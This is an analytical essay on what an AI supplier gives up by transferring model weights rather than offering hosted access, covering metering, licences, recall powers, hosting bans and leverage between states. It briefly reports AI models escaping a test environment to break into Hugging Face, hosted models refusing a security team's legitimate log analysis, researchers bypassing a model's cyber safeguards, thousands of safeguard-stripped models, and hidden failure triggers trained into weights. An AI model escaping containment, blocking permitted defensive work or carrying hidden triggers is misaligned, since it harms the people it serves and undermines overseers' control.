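# Open-weight transfer as an irrevocable grant: what a supplier of AI gives up when it hands over the model

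## Using a model as a service and holding its weights

A company that has built an AI model can let other people use it in two ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and answer requests over the internet, as OpenAI does with GPT-4 and Anthropic with Claude. Or it can release the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, so that anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with V3. Companies and safety researchers have argued over this choice for years, mostly because of concerns about misuse. The choice also matters to governments, because a state that uses a foreign model as a service can lose access if relations worsen, but if it holds the weights, it keeps a working model whatever the other side decides.

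The supplier is whoever controls the model at the start, whether a company, a joint project of several states, or a government that can give orders to either. The recipient is the state or organisation that uses the service or receives the weights.

### What weights are and what it takes to run them

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, and the weights are the numbers in that arithmetic. Training on numerous examples sets their values and so determines how the model behaves, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). A working model also needs its architecture, the code that lays out the structure of the calculations, and inference code, which carries them out. Inference code is a minor obstacle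 because, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out, outside developers can easily write it themselves or have a language model write it.

Computers are a larger expense. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) worked out the requirements for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the model fills 810 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes 11 chips, and the memory for very long inputs (another 123 gigabytes) makes it 12. At about $25,000 a chip, that comes to $300,000 before servers, electricity and staff. Rounding the weights to 8 bits halves the memory they need and cuts the cost of the chips to about $200,000. These are early-2025 figures for a single running copy, and a government that wanted to serve a whole civil service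 would need many. Training, which a recipient of the weights doesn't have to pay for, costs far more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) put one training run at the frontier at $10 million to $100 million, counting only the share of the hardware's cost that the run uses up.

Service access means using a model that stays on computers the supplier controls, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. If a finance ministry uses a hosted model to summarise tax files, its software sends each file to the supplier with a key that identifies the ministry's account. The supplier's servers check the key, perhaps screen the file for forbidden uses, run the model, perhaps screen the answer, and send it back. They also count the tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and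 write, because suppliers usually bill by the token. In the comparison by Solaiman and colleagues, GPT-4 cost $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At any of these steps, the supplier can slow the ministry's requests, raise the price, refuse certain questions, put a different version of the model behind the same address, or close the account. This power to measure, price, limit or refuse use, request by request, is called metering.

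If the ministry ran its own copy, the file would pass only between its own machines, and the supplier could not see, count or refuse it. NTIA treats this lack of visibility as both a benefit, because it keeps data confidential in fields such as healthcare and finance, and a drawback, because the developer cannot monitor use. The ministry could also keep one version of the model for as long as it liked, and could fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behaviour, for a small fraction of the original cost.

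### Open weights, open source and private transfer

Handing over a usable copy of the weights is a transfer. If the supplier puts the weights where anyone may download them, the transfer is a public release and the result is an open-weight model. Companies often call such models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that in the sciences and in software, the term means that outsiders can see how something was made and rebuild it. For an AI model, that would require the training data and the training code, which most developers who publish weights withhold. (Seger and colleagues use "open-source" for any model whose architecture and weights are public, so the term may have this looser meaning in older literature.) A state that has only the weights can run, study and alter the model, but it cannot retrace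 how the supplier made it. For the next model, it must either train its own or ask the supplier again.

A private transfer gives the weights to one or a few named recipients, such as a state, on agreed terms. The terms might include a fee, a list of permitted uses or a promise to guard the file. The recipient gets the same thing as it would from a public release, but fewer others get it, and even that limit may not last. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, calls gating unreliable for downloadable models because recipients can pass the weights on, though it still creates some barrier.

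### What a joint project could offer the states outside it

These distinctions come from commercial practice, but they also apply to proposals for several governments to jointly build frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). Such proposals start from the concentration of AI resources in a few countries. According to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, which leaves states without their own frontier models to choose between dependency and weakness. A joint project would let somewhat more countries own a frontier model, but most still would not.

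The project could offer them three things. It could share outputs, meaning results without the model: in 2020 Google DeepMind gave biologists its AlphaFold 2 system's predictions of coronavirus protein structures before it had built any interface for them to use. It could sell or give service access. Or it could transfer weights. (Proposals for sharing the benefits of AI range more widely, and GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* also covers the sharing of computing power and training programmes.)

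Belfield, who proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading companies, considers giving members either access to a service or the weights themselves. The project could run a central API, which keeps the model safer from theft and misuse. Alternatively, it could send the weights to licensed bodies in each member country, which would fine-tune them and serve their own users. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. Like the power stations, the licensed bodies would need monitoring, in case they copied the model or trained dangerous abilities into it. He discusses countries outside the partnership only in a footnote, where he suggests that they may get access through bargains and calls for more research on what they could bargain with.

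Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes the outsiders' position in more detail. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) The note is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. Countries that agree not to train frontier models would be "in good standing" and would get cheap, restricted API access, a share of the equity and a promise that the project will not use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that refuse would lose all AI-related trade. The project would encrypt its own weights and split them among the founding members, so that no single founder could take them. Releasing weights would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, as would declaring a country out of good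 standing. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could block either.

Forethought describes the terms for outsiders as a way to enforce minimal safety standards on states. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes a milder version, in which access to a joint project's technology rewards countries for accepting limits on, for example, military AI. To outsiders, the same arrangement looks like the dependency that the Oxford blueprint warns of. Service access suits this arrangement well because the project can withdraw it.

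### The argument

The case that a transfer of weights would change this relationship has four premises:

1. Once a recipient holds a copy of the weights and can run it, the supplier cannot withdraw that copy.
2. The supplier cannot meter the use of that copy either.
3. To coerce a recipient through access, a supplier needs a credible threat to withdraw or ration it. So a transfer ends the supplier's power to coerce the recipient through access to that model.
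4. Recalling a model, adding safeguards later and limiting its spread need the same control over the copy. So a transfer ends the supplier's power to do these things as well.

Coercion here means getting a recipient to do something it otherwise would not by threatening to make it worse off. A threat is credible if the recipient believes that the supplier can carry it out and would. How much the threat weighs depends on the recipient's fallback, the best it can do without the supplier's further cooperation, and a simple subtraction gives the supplier's leverage:

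leverage = what the recipient achieves with access − what it achieves with its fallback

Suppose the finance ministry clears 100,000 tax files a month with the hosted model and could clear 60,000 with the best alternative. The supplier's leverage is then the 40,000 files a month the ministry would lose if it were cut off. After a transfer, the ministry can fall back on its own copy, which also clears 100,000 files, so the leverage falls to zero. Premise 2 matters because a supplier that could not cut the ministry off, but could still limit it to 80,000 files, would keep half of its leverage.

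The conclusion from premise 3 covers only the model handed over, not the next model, the chips or anything else the recipient may need from the supplier. How much the supplier gives up depends a good deal on what those are worth.

Premise 4 rests on the fact that a supplier can use the same controls for recall, safeguards and limiting onward spread. Recall is ending the use of a model that other people already have; safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks; onward spread is the passage of the weights, or of models derived from them, to third parties. A supplier can close the account of someone planning a biological attack in the same way that it can close a ministry's account over a trade dispute. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reaches this point from the safety side. It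 reviews an earlier set of risk procedures for frontier AI and finds that many of them assume a developer who can gate access, monitor use or roll back a release, none of which is possible after a public release. The supplier loses these controls, but some of their functions can continue without it. Safeguards trained into the weights stay there until somebody removes them, and a state that receives a model privately may guard the file well for its own reasons.

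### Where the idea comes from

The premises came from a debate about misuse that hardly considered coercion between states. Until the early 2020s, people who worried about publishing AI research mostly asked which parts to release. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, thought this was the wrong question, because a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use without copying it. Under structured access, the supplier lets people use the tool but withholds the information they would need to rebuild or alter it. The supplier sets rules on who may use the model and for what, and prevents users from making a version without those rules.

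Holding back part of the information does not achieve this. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute for the code online could use the model fully, and the rest could not use it at all. Shevlane added that someone who shares information cannot revoke it later and that recipients can easily pass it on. These two points cover most of premises 1 and 4. The chapter also lists ways to protect a copy on the user's own machine, such as licence keys that expire and encrypted weights that need a secret key. If one of these worked, a supplier could deliver a file and still switch it off, and premise 1 would be false for that file. Shevlane thought such methods would probably be less secure than hosting.

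Shevlane also addressed the objection that structured access centralises power in the hands of developers. Part of the reply was that releasing the weights lets everyone use the model as they like but gives them no say in how others use it. This is a fair answer to someone who wants democratic control of AI, but a much weaker one to a government that fears being cut off, because that government wants freedom from the supplier. Shevlane also suggests denying access to governments that would use AI for political repression, which treats the power to exclude a state as one of the advantages of structured access.

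Solaiman's paper of the following year arranged the options in six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, API access, downloadable, and fully open with all components public. The idea of a gradient caught on and helped move the debate beyond "open" versus "closed". But what a supplier can take back changes abruptly between the API and the download, because it can end API access but can't recall weights that others have downloaded. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) raise a related concern, that a spectrum suggests effects grow in step with openness. They class the release of weights as irreversible and ask companies to consider interfaces that let users do more, such as fine-tune a model, while the developer can still withdraw access. They briefly add that governments may have to help people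 harmed by such withdrawals.

Seger and colleagues concluded in 2023 that some highly capable models will be too risky to release, at least at first, because release has no "undo" function and users can ignore any repair the developer publishes. This policy conclusion remains contested, but people with quite different interests agree that release is irreversible. Tse's co-authors include staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models, and their framework calls release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

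In the newest refinement, Solaiman and colleagues distinguish availability (whether a supplier has released a model at all) from accessibility (whether a given person or state can do anything with it). Accessibility depends on computing resources, technical skill and tools, and how well the model serves the user's purpose, for example in the user's own language. A state that holds weights but has no chips to run them may rent computers in somebody else's data centre or pay another company to host the model. In either case, the owner of the machines can turn them off. This is why premise 1 includes the condition that the recipient can run its copy. A government that receives weights from an American project and runs them on an American company's cloud has changed which firm can cut it off, but if Washington can give orders to both the project and the cloud company, the government has gained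 very little.

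## Why delivered weights cannot be withdrawn or metered

According to premises 1 and 2, once a recipient has the weights and can run them, the supplier can neither withdraw that copy nor meter its use. People who write about open models often call a release "irrevocable", which can mean three things. A release is technically irrevocable if the supplier cannot switch a copy off remotely. It is legally irrevocable if the supplier has no right to end the recipient's permission to use the model. It is practically irrevocable if nobody can find and delete every copy.

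A supplier may have the legal right to revoke a licence but no means of stopping the model, so one claim can be true while another is false. Premise 1 depends mainly on the technical claim. It also needs a small part of the practical one, that nobody can get at the copy this particular recipient holds. The supplier's legal right to revoke matters a good deal to a company with offices and bank accounts in the supplier's country, and much less to a government.

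### Downloading and running Kimi K3

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good test case because it is very large and was close to the frontier when it came out. In mid-July 2026 it ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Ferrari (2026), in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. The model's documentation, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives the size as 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits each. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the file should come to:

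2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

A fast institutional connection carries 10 gigabits a second, which is 1.25 gigabytes:

1,400 gigabytes ÷ 1.25 gigabytes per second = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

The actual download is somewhat larger, partly because a 4-bit format also stores scaling factors for the weights. The programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts it at 1.56 terabytes, which would take about 21 minutes to download, or a day and a half on a 100-megabit home connection. The model fits on one large hard drive.

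Running the model is more expensive than storing it. K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for any one token but may use any of the others for the next, so a machine that runs it at a useful speed keeps them all in memory. That takes 20 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost $500,000 at the early-2025 price. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer would be enough.

The downloaded files contain numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Some older file formats can also carry executable code, but the widely used safetensors format holds none. The files do nothing until inference code reads them, so a remote off switch would have to be in that code, which would contact the supplier and stop if it got no permission. But the recipient chooses which inference code to run, can read and rewrite it, and can disconnect the machine from the internet. The supplier therefore cannot switch the model off remotely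 unless it has encrypted the weights or tied them to particular chips, which Moonshot did not do.

A supplier could try to get round this by training the model to fail after a certain date or when it meets a certain phrase. The supplier would have to prepare this sabotage before delivery and could not adjust it afterwards. It would also be a poor tool for coercion, because the supplier cannot threaten a recipient with a hidden fault without revealing that the fault exists. The recipient can then look for it, train it out or change models. A government has good reason to test foreign weights for such faults, but the faults give the supplier far less control than it has over an account.

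### What the supplier no longer sees

Take the finance ministry with 100,000 tax files a month, and suppose it uses K3 as a service. If each file is 20,000 tokens long and each summary 1,000, the ministry sends 2 billion tokens and gets back 100 million. Willison gives Moonshot's prices as $3 per million tokens in and $15 per million out, so the monthly bill is:

2,000 × $3 + 100 × $15 = $7,500

From the token count behind this bill, Moonshot can also tell when the ministry is busy and how fast its use is growing, and if it keeps the requests, it has the tax files too. None of this reaches Moonshot if the ministry runs its own copy. (For this amount of work the service is much cheaper than $500,000 of chips. A ministry that ran its own copy would be paying for privacy and a secure supply.)

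The records a supplier keeps can end up with third parties. Ferrari reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its servers. A developer whose model runs on somebody else's hardware has no such records to hand over.

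In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish and download open models. Hugging Face's security team wanted AI help to analyse the attack, but *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, published by OpenMined, describes how the commercial services' safeguards rejected the logs because they were full of real attack code. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own hardware. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. This is close to a controlled comparison, because the team and the logs were the same. The commercial suppliers were able to refuse the work and had a defensible reason to do so, but Z.ai could not have refused the security team, or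 the attackers if they had used the same model.

Governments already use foreign weights in this way. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, downloaded DeepSeek's weights and evaluated them on its own servers, where it documented censorship and security weaknesses. DeepSeek could not refuse. Governments that restricted DeepSeek that year targeted the hosted service instead. Germany's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove the app, Italy's regulator blocked the company from processing Italian data, and Australia barred the app from official devices. Ferrari points out that all of these measures respond to the app sending what users type to servers in China. A self-hosted copy of the same model does not send any data there.

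So premise 2 holds for a copy on the recipient's own machines. A supplier can still ask for a kind of metering by contract, where the recipient reports its own use and pays for it. How well this works depends on whether the recipient is honest and whether a court can enforce the licence against it.

### What suppliers can revoke on paper

Most open-weight models come with a licence, and licences differ in what they let the supplier take back. The most generous in common use is a standard software licence whose text appears in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004). It grants everyone a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to copy, change and redistribute the work. Only the permission to use the supplier's patents can lapse, which happens if the user sues anyone claiming that the work infringes a patent. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, used this licence in July 2026 for Inkling, a model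 with 975 billion weights. The company could release its next model under stricter terms, but it has no right to withdraw the licence it granted for Inkling.

Meta kept more rights under its *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024). It may terminate the licence of anyone who breaches a term, and that person must then "delete and cease use of" the model. California courts hear any dispute. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same termination clause, and the Chinese company MiniMax uses nearly identical wording under Singapore law.

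Meta can terminate the Llama 3.2 licence only if the user breaches it or sues over intellectual property. The licence also requires that use comply with applicable laws, "including trade compliance laws and regulations". If the US government put new trade restrictions on a country, users there could be in breach without having changed anything they do. This gives the supplier's government, at least on paper, a way to end the permission.

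Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the company's older open models, go further by reserving the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that Google believes breaks the terms. The terms describe no mechanism for remote restriction. They cover both hosted and downloaded versions of Gemma, and Google can easily restrict a hosted version remotely. It would have the same right over a file on a ministry's own servers, but no way to exercise it.

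K3's licence targets a narrower group. A company that sells access to models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. The threshold counts all revenue, not just revenue from K3, so Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* predicts that the clause will catch almost every cloud company that resells models. Organisations that run K3 internally owe Moonshot nothing. A ministry can therefore run K3 for its own staff without an agreement, while a state-owned cloud company that sells K3 to other agencies would probably need one.

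Moonshot can recover some metering through such contracts, because a host has to count tokens to bill its own customers and can pass on a share of the revenue. Within hours of K3's release, OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, listed seven providers of the model, most charging Moonshot's own price. Moonshot could also tell these hosts to drop a customer if its agreements allowed it. The clause works because the hosts are companies with revenue to lose and assets that a court can seize.

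Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since a training process rather than a person sets the numbers. If copyright does not protect them, a licence like Meta's is only a contract, and it may not bind someone who got the file from a third party and never accepted the terms.

### What a breach costs a state

In November 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported the best-known breach by people working for a state. In a paper published that June, six Chinese researchers described fine-tuning an early Llama model with 13 billion weights on 100,000 military dialogue records. They made ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and answering commanders' questions. The researchers came from three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. In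 another paper, two researchers at a state aircraft maker described using Llama 2 to train electronic warfare strategies.

Meta's terms prohibit military use and espionage. Its director of public policy told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", but Reuters noted that the company had few ways to enforce the policy on a public model. Meta could terminate the researchers' permission, demand that they delete the files, and sue in California. Foreign states are generally immune from suit in American courts, with exceptions such as commercial activity, and a military research institute would have a strong claim to immunity. Even if Meta won, someone would have to delete the model from computers inside the Academy's buildings in China.

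Meta also could not easily punish the researchers by withholding the next model, because it published Llama 4 openly the following year and they could download that too. The only policy change that followed favoured Meta's own government. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, records that Meta changed its policy that November to let US government agencies use its models.

The case is weak evidence that Llama helped the Chinese army. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records a drop in the ocean next to the trillions of tokens that go into most models. The case is stronger evidence about licences, because a state's researchers broke an explicit term and published the fact under their own names, and the visible consequence for them was some bad press.

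A breach can have more serious consequences when a state acts through companies that trade abroad. A state-owned bank with a branch in San Francisco has property that a Californian court can reach, so it might hesitate to ignore a demand to delete the model. A state can also lose the supplier's goodwill, which matters if it wants a private transfer of the next model. These consequences come from the rest of the relationship, and none of them gives the supplier the delivered copy back.

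### Attempts to take a model back

Suppliers have tried to withdraw published models. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed the company's required toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abusive text. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now remove it from the internet. OctoAI, a commercial host, also kept offering the model, under another name, and published its own toxicity results. It explained in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* that it had put the model online almost as Microsoft was taking it down.

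The next year Microsoft had a stronger reason to act. In August 2025 it published VibeVoice, a model that turns text into long, realistic conversations between several speakers. Early in September the company announced on the project's page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated intent. According to a developer's log on PyPI (2025), a public library of Python software, Microsoft deleted the code and the larger version of the model on 4 September, and the developer posted backups of both. On 5 September the project page returned without the code, which Microsoft said would stay down until it was confident that misuse was "no longer possible". By 6 September other people had published unofficial code for fine-tuning the model. Microsoft could do nothing about misuse of copies that other people already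 had. The uploader of one later copy, Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models*, argued that it was entirely legal because Microsoft had released the weights under the permissive MIT licence and that licence still applied.

The clearest example in 2026 came from Hugging Face, a site that distributes models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July it had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, and many were still there. A website can immediately delete any file on its own servers, which gives it much more control than a developer has over downloaded copies. But it still has to decide which of several thousand files to delete, and people who have already downloaded them keep their copies.

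Withdrawal is probably easier in general than these cases suggest. Failed withdrawals make news, while an obscure model that nobody saved may disappear for good. People wanted WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice, but demand for a frontier model would be far greater, and a government that relied on one would routinely keep backups.

They are also all public releases. A supplier that has given the weights only to one ministry knows who has them and can ask for them back. The ministry might even agree and wipe its servers in front of inspectors, but the inspectors could not easily establish that nobody had kept a copy on a hard drive, since one drive could hold K3 several times over. A private recipient can therefore return a model voluntarily, but the supplier cannot force it to or be sure that it has.

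### The European Commission's power of recall

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act looks like an exception. It allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, the Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and they cover both hosted and open-weight models, including those that foreign companies put on the European market. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not if a model presents "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

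The request goes to the provider, so its effect depends on what the provider still controls. If the Commission asked Moonshot to recall K3, Moonshot could close its own service to European customers, delete its page on Hugging Face and stop signing agreements with European hosts. It could also tell existing hosts to stop, if their agreements allowed it. K3's licence may therefore make a recall more effective than one for a model under Apache 2.0, whose developer has no contract with the hosts.

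Moonshot could not retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, and OpenMined says the same of open-weight providers in general. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure that aims to have it returned, taken out of service or disabled. An open-weight developer could presumably pursue that aim by publishing a notice asking everyone to delete the files. A finance ministry in Brazil would be free to ignore it. A defence ministry inside the EU might be too, since the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

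The same power is much more serious for a state that uses a model as a service. If the Commission had a hosted model recalled, the provider could shut it down for a European ministry within hours. The ministry therefore depends on both the supplier and every government that can give the supplier orders.

### Bans on hosting

A government that cannot reach the copies may still be able to regulate the companies that most people need to get or run a model. MacCarthy (2026) makes this objection best, in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He wants the United States to ban models, open or closed, that fail a safety assessment, and he rejects the common view that a ban on open weights is unenforceable. Most people would need a platform like Hugging Face to download a banned model, or servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run it, and American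 law applies to all of these companies. Some people would evade the ban, as some evade laws against guns and child pornography, but governments don't consider those laws useless. A banned model would still circulate illegally, but ordinary companies would avoid it.

This seems right for ordinary users, as K3 illustrates. Few businesses own 20 high-end chips, so most will use K3 through a host. The large hosts need a contract with Moonshot, which Interconnected points out makes a ban easier to write. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that merely downloading open weights might count as an exempt transfer of "information", in which case it is unclear whether the courts would let the government prohibit it. But a paid agreement with a Chinese company is plainly a transaction, which the government has several legal tools to block. If it used them, K3 could become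 scarce in the United States within weeks.

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reported in September that administration officials were weighing trade restrictions on Moonshot and an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. More than 230 companies and organisations had signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) noted that the signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and later OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic. Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful. She writes that every restriction Congress has enacted so far works through the government's own purchasing, such as an order to clear DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. That order does recall weights, which is feasible because the Pentagon can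 search its own computers.

MacCarthy's comparison with guns depends on the same kind of authority. Where gun bans work, they work because the police can search houses and prosecute owners. No American agency can do this to a foreign ministry. MacCarthy accepts this limit. He sees the enforcement problem as "offshore facilities" and companies and customers beyond American jurisdiction, and his remedy is international cooperation, above all with China. Cooperation might work well against criminals, because every government would like to stop them, but against a state that wants to keep its copy, it would require that state's consent.

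If Washington did all of these things after the finance ministry had installed K3 on its own servers, the ministry could keep processing tax files as before. It would already have the files that Hugging Face deleted, and it doesn't use the American clouds that would stop hosting K3 or deal with Moonshot, which the Treasury would sanction. The ministry might lose some things around the model, such as tools that outside developers would have written for it or contractors willing to work with it. It would lose the model itself only if it had rented its computers from an American company.

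A ban is more effective against a state that does not yet have the weights, but that state usually has time to download them first. Senior American officials publicly threatened Moonshot with sanctions several days before it released K3, and the release went ahead. Any government worried about a later ban could have saved the files on the day of release, for the price of a hard drive, and put off buying chips until it needed them. Some developers appear to reason similarly. OpenMined cites reports that the US government's use of its review scheme to delay new models is pushing developers towards open weights, because nobody can then press them to switch a model off.

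## How control of access gives leverage, and what a transfer does to it

According to premise 3, a supplier can coerce a recipient through access only while it can credibly threaten to withdraw or ration that access, so handing over the weights ends the power. This is nearly obvious for the file itself, which the supplier can no longer reach. The harder questions are how much power the supplier had before the transfer and whether giving the recipient a copy removes all of it. Two events in 2026 help answer both. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for almost three weeks, and in July, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in.

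### What a supplier can do to its users

A supplier that hosts a model can close a ministry's account, limit its use, raise the price, refuse particular tasks, alter the model or swap in a weaker one, and read the ministry's prompts and the model's replies.

Closing the account would do the most damage, but the threat to do it is the hardest to believe, because the supplier would lose a customer and probably frighten other customers. Schelling (1980) describes the general problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Once a threat has failed, the threatener usually has nothing to gain from carrying it out, and the other side knows this in advance. One remedy is to break the threat into small steps. A donor that threatens to end all aid over some misspent money may convince nobody, because ending it would hurt both sides. If the donor deducts a little for each misuse, the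 recipient soon learns to expect the next deduction. Schelling adds that landlords get rid of tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them.

Metering suits this method well. Suppose that each month a trade dispute continues, the supplier cuts the finance ministry's monthly quota of 100,000 tax files by another 2,000. At Kimi K3's prices, each cut would cost the supplier $150 a month in fees. No single cut would justify a diplomatic crisis, but after ten months the ministry's quota would be down to 80,000 files.

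Refusals and alterations are also useful to a supplier because the user can rarely prove what happened. A ministry that gets worse answers during a dispute may suspect the supplier of weakening the model on purpose, but a stricter safety filter or a shortage of computers would look the same from outside, and the ministry cannot rerun last month's version to compare. Reading the traffic shows the supplier which work depends on the model and when the deadlines fall. This is not itself a threat, but it helps the supplier choose the threat that would hurt most.

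### Trade dependence and chokepoints

Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a state can gain power over its trading partners from the benefits they get out of the trade. He called this the "influence effect". As the economist Barry Eichengreen explains, a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself. Hirschman's main case was Germany, which in the 1930s became the chief customer of Bulgaria and several of its neighbours. The trade was a small share of Germany's total and a large share of theirs. A partner stands to lose whatever it gains from such trade, and the loss is worse if it needs a long time to find other buyers or suppliers. Similarly, the ministry's fear of losing a model depends on how much better the model is than the next-best option and how long it would take to switch.

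Hirschman looked mostly at pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, studied networks in which a few hubs carry most of the traffic. A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. It can also limit or punish others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their leading example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments. Banks built it in the 1970s, and by 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States and its European allies can together obtain its data and exclude a country's banks from it.

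A state with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it use that authority. In 2019, Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could read much of the world's internet traffic but had no domestic institution for cutting other states off from it. They expected that such institutions might change if a government perceived a new threat. Hosted AI has since become a good example. The strongest American models run on servers whose owners must obey American orders, and in June 2026 the government found a legal instrument for closing those models to foreigners.

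The theory fits AI less well in that a ministry can change models without persuading anyone else to move, whereas a bank cannot easily leave SWIFT while other banks still use it. Farrell and Newman exclude from their theory goods that many suppliers sell and that need no shared network. Control of a leading model is therefore a strong chokepoint only if the alternatives are much worse or take a long time to set up. The supplier's leverage then depends, as Hirschman argued, on what the partner would lose.

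### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, especially against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Three days later the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive gave no details of the security concern.

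The directive took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, though CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

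The government had learned of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable found software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, wrote code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic considered this routine defensive work. When Anthropic repeated the test, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities.

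Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose" and wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers saw the June order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its models were. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the motive was a vendetta or extreme caution, and was astonished that the order would bar Britain from the best American models.

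Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

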